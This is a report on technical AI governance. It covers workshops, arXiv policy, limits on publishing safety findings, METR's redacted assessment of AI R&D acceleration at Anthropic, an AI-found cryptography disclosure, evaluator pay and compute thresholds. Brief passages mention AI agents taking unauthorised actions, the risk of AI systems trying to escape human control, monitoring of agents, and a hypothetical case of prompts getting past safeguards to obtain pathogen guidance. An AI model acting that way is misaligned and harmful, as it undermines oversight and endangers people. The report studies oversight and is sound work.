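Workshops suit a young field. A student can present unfinished work, find collaborators and still publish the final version somewhere more prestigious. People from nonprofits and government can take part without adapting to the slow schedule of academic journals. When Soder and Wei proposed the 2026 ICML workshop, they also cited the field's lack of a regular venue of its own.

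### The ICML workshops and their successors

The first ICML workshop on technical AI governance met in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. Its eight organisers included Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Anka Reuel of Stanford, and Lisa Soder of interface, a think tank. Another organiser, Carlos Mougan, was speaking for the EU AI Office by that December. The workshop's themes, according to interface's *Technical infrastructure for AI oversight*, were monitoring what models can do, making outside audits reliable, detecting problematic training data and stopping dangerous AI activities.

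The programme, Bucknall, Soder and colleagues' *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025), lists 27 papers and their authors. Five of the papers had talks. The programme does not give the number of submissions, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the workshop was. The field is small enough that six of the 27 papers had at least one author who also worked on the 2025 transparency index or on either edition of the agent index. A paper led by Longpre on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems had the most authors, with 34.

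Soder and Kevin Wei of Harvard Law School, who is also an author of the agent index, organised the second workshop, held in Seoul on 10 July 2026. MIRI's technical governance team had one paper at the first workshop and six at the second. Six papers would have been more than a fifth of the 2025 list, so one nonprofit can contribute a large share of the papers at a workshop of this size.

Others have begun to organise similar meetings. The *2026 International Workshop on Technologies for AI Governance*, scheduled for late November in Hong Kong, asked for abstracts of no more than two pages. Full papers were due at the end of December and reviewers' comments at the end of January 2027, so authors could use the discussion at the workshop to improve their papers before formal review.

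### arXiv's new limits

Many workshop papers also appear on arXiv, a free website where researchers post work before or without peer review. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic standards. AI has made papers much easier to write, and arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions.

In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The Decoder reported that arXiv had never officially accepted either kind, though moderators had often let them through. It also reported that ordinary research on the social effects of technology could still appear.

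The rule matters more to technical AI governance than to most of computer science, because surveys and position papers have helped to define the field. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues published a survey, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, and a position paper, *Position*. Similar papers may now have to pass review at a journal or main conference before arXiv accepts them, since a workshop's light review is unlikely to be enough. Stanford researchers can post papers that arXiv refuses in the Stanford Digital Repository, which provides a permanent identifier. A nonprofit can post a paper on its own website, though fewer researchers may see it there.

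Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026) called the cap a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. arXiv received 40,363 papers in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 support requests. An arXiv adviser told Gault (2026) that a small share of authors were sending in many weak papers and delaying everyone else's.

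Avasthi (2026) objected that the cap ties the pace of science to how many hours volunteers can spare, and pointed out that even rejected papers count towards it. Someone who works alone and uses AI to produce sound results quickly could lose out. Teams can easily get around the cap because, as the blogger telescoper (2026) noted, it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Three colleagues could post six papers like MIRI's in one month, while one person would need three.

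The author cap did not reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 papers in October. For technical AI governance, the volume of papers may be a bigger problem than the cap, since an official looking for a useful paper has far more to search through.

### What officials need

Machine-learning reviewers want new methods that work in general. An official may need to know by next month whether one company's test satisfies one article of a law, and a promising prototype is little help with that. FAR.AI ran a conference in Washington in March 2026 to close this gap. According to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, it brought together more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists, and three think tanks helped organise it.

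The gap is narrower at the governance workshops than at other machine-learning conferences, because some of the speakers work for governments. The 2025 EurIPS programme included a talk by Mougan and Wout Schellaert of the EU AI Office on proportionality in evaluations of systemic risk, a practical problem for a regulator that has to decide how much testing to demand. Oliver Makins of AISI spoke about measuring whether AI agents take unauthorised actions. Talks like these let officials tell researchers which problems they face, even if the officials never use the poster papers.

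Some of the papers also address problems that inspectors would face. Naci Cankaya's prize-winning method for reproducing a model's output, for example, would make it harder for a developer to lie about what its chips had computed. The transparency index may have had a more direct effect on policy. Wan and colleagues write that its first edition contributed to the AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress, though this is their own account.

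The objection is stronger when officials need the same measurement every year. A workshop paper can introduce a good test, but the students who wrote it may have graduated by the time a regulator wants a third year of results.

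## Who decides what may be published?

University researchers mostly decide for themselves when to publish. But much of the best evidence about advanced AI comes from unreleased models, companies' internal records and intelligence agencies. Those who supply it usually limit what researchers can publish. Researchers face five kinds of restriction: official clearance and classification, confidentiality agreements with developers, legal duties of secrecy, review by an employer or sponsor, and their own judgment that a true result is too dangerous to spread. More than one can apply to the same paper.

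### Official clearance and classification

A researcher at a British government institute such as AISI needs official permission to publish work done for the state. Officials can refuse permission because a result is sensitive, or delay publication because the timing is awkward. The researcher can argue with more senior officials, but no outside body routinely decides whether a study should be published. Outsiders can request a document under freedom-of-information law and appeal a refusal to an independent commissioner, though the law exempts much national-security material.

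Classification is stricter, because anyone who leaks a classified result may go to prison. In the United States, an authorized official can classify a finding if its release could damage national security. President Obama's 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. Under the order, anyone can ask an agency to review a classified document and can appeal a refusal to a panel of officials from several agencies.

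Officials can also stop publication without classifying anything, as they reportedly did in June 2026 when they told CAISSI to pause its public reports. An informal instruction like this is harder to challenge than a formal decision.

### Confidentiality agreements with developers

A developer that gives an outsider an unreleased model usually wants confidentiality in return, which affects much more than the final report. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the highest of which excludes most colleagues. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can read its answers. Staff may comment on a company only from public information. METR also asks them to avoid broad remarks, such as saying that no company is close to a certain ability, because listeners might infer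 what they have seen. Even confirming that METR has no access to something can reveal information.

The developer can refuse to allow publication, and the evaluator can then only negotiate or stop working with the company. METR's terms have improved over time. After its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed from the report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that the removals had not affected its conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control or the right to approve publication.

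METR takes no payment for these assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that METR could test without anyone's consent.

### Secrecy under the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes secrecy on the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, including the scientific panel and the outside experts who test models for the AI Office. They must protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the conduct of investigations. A professor who joins the panel may therefore see companies' answers to the AI Office but can't use them in a paper.

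The article leaves officials free to warn of a danger. It also keeps the exception in EU trade-secrets law for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

A company can ask the EU's General Court to stop the Commission from releasing material that the company considers a trade secret. A citizen who is refused a document can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the same court or complain to the European Ombudsman. Either route can take much longer than a model stays at the frontier.

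### Review at RAND

RAND's own peer reviewers can require changes before the think tank publishes a report. Some sponsors can also influence what is published. RAND's reports for the Pentagon often carry a note that they were reviewed for security by the sponsor and by the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review, which clears Pentagon documents for release. Researchers can contest that office's decision in writing, but a sponsor that paid for a study to guide its own planning may keep it unpublished.

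Work funded by donations does not go through a sponsor's security review, so RAND could publish its report on the theft of model weights, including 38 methods of attack. RAND's researchers still had to decide themselves how much detail to include.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the danger such researchers have to judge. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

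Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a public but little-noticed danger. A template hazard arises when people copy a bad example. A signalling hazard arises when someone's behaviour reveals a hidden fact about them. An evocation hazard arises when a vivid presentation has an effect that the bare facts would not.

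A second classification groups information by the kind of harm it causes. Some information strengthens an enemy or a business rival. Other information damages markets and social norms, leads people into error, spoils something they value, or helps someone attack computer systems. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people abilities that turn out to be dangerous.

When researchers judge a hazard alone, nobody can overrule them, so the least cautious group can decide for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If five teams make the same discovery and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Consulting the other teams would reduce that risk, but a team often doesn't know that the others exist.

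An organisation can instead set a general rule. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Such a rule prevents some rash decisions, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in harmless work.

### One finding in five settings

Suppose a team finds that a model will guide someone with modest training through a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. The following paragraphs apply each setting's rules and practices to this hypothetical case.

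The finding includes the conclusion that the model is dangerous, the score and test design behind it, the prompts that got past the safeguards, and the model's answers. No responsible team would publish the answers, and few would publish working prompts before the developer had fixed the problem. How soon the public would learn the rest depends on where the team works.

| Setting | Who hears first | What the public could learn, and when | Who could say no |
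|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, testing before release | The developer and security officials, probably within days | A general result, after the model's launch | The government; the developer, over its own secrets |
| EU AI Office, using its legal powers | The developer; national authorities, in confidence | A warning if the danger is urgent; otherwise a decision without trade secrets, perhaps months later | The Commission; a court, if the company sues |
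| RAND, testing a public model with donated money | Officials, in a private briefing | A report after peer review, probably months later | RAND |
| Nonprofit evaluator, testing before release | The developer | Conclusions and some evidence, after launch, with a note on redactions | The developer, over non-public information |
| University group, testing a public model | The developer, if the group chooses to tell it | A paper within days or weeks | The group itself |

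AISI would probably learn of the danger before the university group, and it could brief ministers on details it would never publish. The AI Office could order the company to reduce the risk.

The nonprofit's freedom to disclose its findings would depend most on the agreement it had signed, which might bar it from warning a government about an unreleased model. If it tested a public model without the developer's help, it would be about as free as the university group.

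The university group could publish fastest, but it might get little advice. A university ethics board mainly protects study participants, and under American federal rules such boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. Workshop reviewers would see the paper only after the group had written it, and by then the group might have posted it online.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

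METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

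In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff much the same internal access as its own employees. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not make all its safety evidence public, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would instead see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), six people received this access, and Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

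Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main public evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

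The public can see only part of the evidence for these estimates. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

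According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anyone predicting whether the acceleration will continue would want to read it. Readers also can't judge the disagreement within METR's team, because they can't see all the evidence its members disagreed about.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. If so, publishing it would create two of Bostrom's hazards, by helping Anthropic's rivals and by speeding up a technology that may be dangerous. But since the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead and slow its competitors, outsiders cannot tell how much it would have removed for safety alone.

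METR's access did expose one case of selective release. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

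The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, had already criticised such reliance in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The essay argued that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can withhold a client's records because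 their profession has agreed rules for checking them, but AI evaluators are still working out what to check.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, then asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. The company refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

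Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title. He accepted that commercial secrets might have to go unpublished, but argued that this was no reason to withhold them from a committee that would read them in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He added that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. A Commons committee can formally demand documents, but it has little practical power over a foreign company that refuses. Mowshowitz wanted the US Congress, which has more power over Anthropic, to subpoena the company, though he also thought heavy redaction was acceptable if it was necessary to get the report.

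### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld much more. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. According to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they also consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when".

The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of their discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

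Leaving out the methods avoids a data hazard, and leaving out the algorithms' names reduces an idea hazard, since an expert who knows that a particular algorithm has a flaw knows much better where to look. Some idea hazard remains, because rivals and hostile states now know that AI can find such weaknesses. But the companies could hardly have said nothing while asking everyone to replace their encryption sooner.

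The partial disclosure caused confusion. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had made discoveries about cryptography in current use, but found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then fell back by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin's security depends on a kind of mathematics that the companies had not described as either safe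 or weak.

Anthropic had been far more open about cryptography in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could publish the details without helping criminals.

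Outsiders could check those results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A small improvement in an attack on AES is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem states the right claim.

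Nobody can do this publicly for the December findings. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. That is evidence that the weaknesses are real, but it doesn't help a bank or a software company work out which of its systems to fix first.

The companies described their dealings with the government as consultation, so it is unclear whether either company could have published over an official's objection. An independent cryptographer who thinks they have withheld too much has no one to appeal to. Secrecy also may not protect the public for long. The companies themselves cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

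### Publishing part of a result

Even people who favour openness have reasons to keep some results back. Working prompts for making a pathogen would help a terrorist far more than most readers. If a company expected evaluators to publish its trade secrets, it would stop letting them in, and the public would learn less. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR (2026) reported that attackers had systematically probed its systems that May and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had left exposed by mistake. The attackers failed, but METR counted the incident as a near miss.

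One compromise is staged release. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell its maker first and publish later, often after 90 days, so the maker has time to fix it. Flaws in cryptography need a longer delay, because users everywhere have to replace the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, but their joint statement gives no date for publishing the methods. With even a provisional date, other cryptographers would know when they could expect to check the work.

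Another option is to publish a summary and show the full version to a few people in confidence. Anthropic's August report shows how a summary can mislead without an outright falsehood, and why someone outside the company needs to compare the two versions. METR compared the full and redacted reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and judged the redactions justified on balance.

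Such a check covers only what the reviewer agrees to examine. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR did not consider whether the company was right to leave out the non-public evidence the report relied on. No passage was redacted, but readers still could not see the internal surveys and tests behind the claims.

A redaction note partly solves this problem because readers learn what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their own redactions in a similar way. The note is more credible when the evaluator writes it, because a company has an interest in calling its omissions minor.

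Evaluators have to secure the right to publish such a note before they start work, when a company that wants an outside assessment has a reason to offer good terms. After an unwelcome finding, the company has much less reason to do so, and the evaluator may already have signed away the right to tell anyone.

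## Whom can each setting hire and keep?

An evaluator often competes for staff with the same developer it negotiates with over what it may publish. People who can test a frontier model can usually also help build one, and developers pay far more.

### Advertised pay

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, a 2026 advertisement for a job studying the dangers of autonomous AI systems, lists a salary of $320,000 to $850,000. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), which advertises a job assessing frontier models at the US testing centre, lists $121,785 to $197,200. Anthropic's minimum is 2.6 times the centre's, and its maximum is 4.3 times as high. This fits the warning from 80,000 Hours that the pay gap with industry widens with seniority.

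The other figures in the table come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, RAND's *AI Security Resident* and METR's job listings (2026). The job closest to a university post is at The Alan Turing Institute (2026), a British research institute that several universities helped found. The conversions use $1.30 to the pound, the rate in GovAI's advertisement.

| Setting | Employer and post | Date | Advertised annual pay | In US dollars |
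|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a university | Alan Turing Institute, research associate | August 2026 | £45,505–£51,465 | $59,000–$67,000 |
| Government institute | AISI, research engineer or scientist | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | $84,500–$188,500 |
| US civil service | CAISI (now CAISSI), member of technical staff | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | same |
| Think tank | RAND, AI security resident | April 2026 | $118,500–$261,400 | same |
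| Nonprofit evaluator | METR, member of technical staff | March 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | same |
| Frontier developer | Anthropic, research engineer | 2026 | $320,000–$850,000 | same |

Salary ranges are hard to compare because the jobs differ in seniority and San Francisco and Berkeley are expensive. The ranges also leave out the shares that AI companies commonly give their staff and the British government's generous pension contributions. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the top level.

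Even so, METR's lowest salary is above the highest at AISI, the US centre or RAND. METR's *Careers* page describes its base pay as competitive with the top AI companies. In 2024 METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, and the bottom of its range has since risen by more than half. Donors who want independent testing can evidently pay close to market rates for it. GovAI pays its researchers much less, typically £84,000 to £103,500 in London or $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington, though few of them could earn an engineer's salary elsewhere.

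Government pay has barely changed. The US centre offered $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. AISI's total pay was the same in September 2026 as in an advertisement that Jobijoba reposted in April 2025, because AISI had raised base salaries and cut allowances by the same amount.

### Britain's exceptions

British departments normally have to fill civil-service jobs through fair and open competition, which can take months. AISI's candidates were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring. The law lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. AISI's department argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the skills elsewhere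 in government.

From 2024 the Commission tested "class approvals" with AISI. A class approval is given before the candidates are known, and lets a department hire several people without open competition or individual approval. In return, AISI had to keep to agreed types of role, hold technical and behavioural interviews, and report regularly. The Commission later raised the number of exceptions AISI's department could make and extended the method to other organisations.

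The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 senior appointees at AISI, including the heads of testing and alignment. Some are engineers who manage nobody, because a high salary is enough to put someone in Pay Band 2. All 15 have temporary appointments of 24 months. To stay longer, they would probably have to win an open competition or get another exception, so hiring quickly in this way makes it harder to keep people.

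AISI pays more than normal civil-service rates by adding a "technical allowance" to a standard base salary. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, for a total of £145,000. AISI has limited room to go higher, because senior officials earn little more. *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reported a maximum salary of £174,000 for the director general in charge of AI at the department AISI then belonged to. By comparison, METR's lowest salary is worth about £220,000.

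### American rules

The US centre has hired under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use when they face a severe shortage of candidates. The centre then does not have to rank applicants or give preference to military veterans, according to a NIST advertisement. NIST also has its own performance-based pay system.

Neither arrangement removes the pay ceiling. The top of the centre's range is also the limit for most federal salaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice that limit in total compensation. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, so even the most generous scale would fall short of METR's minimum. Mahmood also blamed slow hiring, as well as divestment rules that can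 force officials to sell shares in companies their work affects. Selling those shares could cost an engineer leaving an AI company more than the cut in salary. Mahmood wanted Congress to create a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists.

Job security, once the main attraction of government work, is weak too. New staff at the centre may have to serve a one-year trial, and they lose the job at the end of it unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. A fast hiring procedure was also no help at the end of September 2026, when none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

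### Nationality, clearance and fixed terms

CAISI employs only US citizens. A cyber post that NIST advertised for it in February 2026 also required a current top-secret clearance with access to intelligence material. Few people hold such a clearance unless they have worked for the military, an intelligence agency or one of their contractors, so the requirement excludes most machine-learning researchers.

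The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but some of them cannot work on everything. AISI says its ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a repost of an AISI advertisement from October 2025, calls for the ordinary clearance and a willingness to apply for the highest. A researcher who has just arrived from California could test a chatbot's safeguards but would probably have to wait years to see the most secret intelligence.

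Nonprofits and companies have more freedom to hire foreigners. Anthropic sponsors visas, and METR can usually get foreign engineers an H-1B work visa without the annual lottery, because nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap on those visas. GovAI sponsors visas in Britain, but only in exceptional cases in the United States.

Outside government, the main obstacle to keeping people is the fixed-term grant. An employer whose funding ends in two years cannot safely offer a longer contract. GovAI's fellows have two-year contracts, RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) is also a fixed-term post, and the Alan Turing Institute offered a team leader a two-year post at £70,179 to £85,000. Universities can offer a few people tenure, a permanent post that protects professors who criticise powerful companies. They award it mostly for publications, so an engineer who is good at running other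 people's tests has little chance of getting it.

### What $10 million buys

CAISSI's annual budget is $10 million, and AISI's is about eight times that. Suppose each body spent 60% of its budget on engineers and 40% on computing, with nothing for managers, travel or grants. An engineer in the middle of CAISSI's pay range earns about $160,000 a year. Benefits, office space and equipment might add $80,000, for a total of about $240,000. An AI chip rented continuously at $2.50 an hour costs $21,900 a year.

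| | $10 million | $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at CAISSI's pay | 25 | 200 |
| Engineers at METR's pay instead | 10 | 81 |
| Chips rented for a year | 183 | 1,461 |

The twenty-five engineers are split into six teams of about four, so one resignation could remove the only person who understands a particular test. The White House reportedly plans to take three senior officials from the centre, which would be a serious loss for a body of that size.

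Neither budget would buy enough computing to train a frontier model. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that speed, the smaller budget pays for about 2.3 × 10^24 operations a year and the larger for 1.8 × 10^25. Only the larger figure exceeds the EU's threshold, and it is less than a fifth of California's. Both bodies therefore have to study models that companies have trained.

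Testing is much cheaper. AISI paid $85 for one run of an Anthropic model on its cyber range. At that price, $4 million would cover about 47,000 runs, far more than 25 people could analyse carefully, so a small institute is probably shorter of people than of computing. The actual AISI has over 100 technical staff rather than 200, because it also pays for other staff and outside research. But it can use public supercomputers as well as the computing it rents.

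### Routes in

Fellowships let people try the work before they commit to it. GovAI's Washington fellowship takes about 20 people at a time, and some of its scholars go on secondment to governments, working there temporarily while still employed by their original organization. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* ranks fellowships among the best ways into policy work, though many require an advanced degree. It advises against starting in a low-level civil-service job, because promotion to an influential post is usually slow.

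The US centre has other ways to bring in researchers while its teams are not hiring. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits. One team also takes part in the National Academies' research associateship programme, which has rounds in February and August. Under a separate scheme, NIST pays for researchers to work with it through a university. NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026), for example, is a post in AI and cybersecurity advertised by George Washington University. These placements bring in skills without adding permanent staff, but researchers may leave just as they become useful.

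### Moves between testers and developers

People have moved in both directions. Paul Christiano led a language-model alignment team at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In April 2024 the Commerce Department announced that he would be head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement with the institute. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. Kevin Klyman scored companies' transparency at Stanford, then took a job at Google. Others stay in government. Ollie Ilott, the former director of AISI, became the science department's interim director general for AI in August 2025, according to Dunton.

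Moves to developers raise the worry that a tester who hopes to work for a company will go easy on it, even without a bribe. An engineer earning £105,000 who could make several times as much at the company under test may describe a weakness more gently or avoid an awkward question. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because they rarely learn which tests an evaluator decided not to run.

There is no public evidence that testers at AISI or its American counterpart have softened their judgments of companies that might later hire them. AISI's testers reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined. The incentive also seems mixed, since finding a flaw that a company's own staff missed is a good way to impress that company. Softer judgment would more likely show in how serious testers said a flaw was, or in their advice about whether to delay a release, and most of that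 advice is private.

Defenders of these moves reply that governments cannot get the knowledge any other way. Developers do not tell AISI how they train their best models. AISI's red team works with former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who cannot share their old employers' secrets but know how such companies run tests and where problems tend to appear. A ban on hiring them would make a government institute more dependent on what companies chose to explain. But having worked at a developer can also count against a recruit, as it reportedly did for Collin Burns at the US centre.

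METR has begun to get inside knowledge another way, by placing its own researchers inside frontier developers to investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their AI agents, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. The researchers still work for METR, but months beside a company's staff could make them more sympathetic to the company.

Several safeguards address conflicts of interest. CAISI's staff must declare their financial interests within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. US federal law also bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. British civil servants may need permission to take a related job outside government, and this permission can come with conditions such as a ban on lobbying. These rules work best against existing shares and job offers, and do little about an engineer who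 hopes for an offer next year. Because the American declarations are confidential, the public also has to trust the agency to act on them. METR's high salaries may help more, since its staff have less to gain by leaving.

### Why people stay, and for how long

AISI advertises early access to frontier models, plenty of computing power, influence over how companies release AI, and freedom from commercial pressure. It also says staff can publish and work with outside researchers. Staff have said little publicly about which of these benefits matter. Early access was also uncertain when applications for the red team closed on 30 September 2026, because the White House had not yet reversed its request to the companies.

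Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Their source is the Civil Service Commission's account, which quotes Leung and the Commission's chief executive, both of whom helped set up the scheme they were praising. The published list of appointees is better evidence that AISI can recruit, but it doesn't show how many people turned down an offer or left early.

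There is even less evidence about retention. None of the employers in the pay table appears to publish a turnover rate for its technical staff. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News mentions departures from CAISSI but gives no number, and 80,000 Hours describes high turnover in US government policy jobs but gives no rate. Changes of director are easy to count, but they depend more on politics than on engineers' pay. Better evidence will come in 2027, when the two-year appointments on the Civil Service Commission's list begin to expire.

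## Which research reaches law and policy, and by what route?

Most people who fund or do this research want it to change decisions about AI, but it is hard to show that a particular paper did. Even if a new law closely resembles something researchers proposed a year earlier, its drafters may have got the idea from a company, a campaign group or another country's law.

### What counts as evidence

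Timing is the weakest evidence that research influenced a policy. A paper that came out after a decision cannot have caused it, but many papers come out before any decision. A citation shows that officials knew about the research, though they may have cited it to defend a choice they had already made. Drafting records are better evidence because they show who wrote a text and how it changed. Testimony is more credible from a minister, who gains little by crediting an outside researcher, than from a think tank, which may credit itself to impress donors.

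It is reasonable to credit research with influencing a decision if the decision contains something specific from the research, such as a number or an unusual duty, and a record from the officials who made the decision connects the two. If the detail appears but no such record exists, influence is at most probable, and less so if many people were proposing the same thing. Even a good record doesn't prove that officials would have decided differently without the research.

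### Compute thresholds

Researchers measured training compute years before lawmakers took an interest in it. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom founded the research nonprofit Epoch AI, published a larger set of estimates in 2022.

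Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can make such an estimate. The chips perform about six operations per weight for each token of training text, two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the weight. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's.

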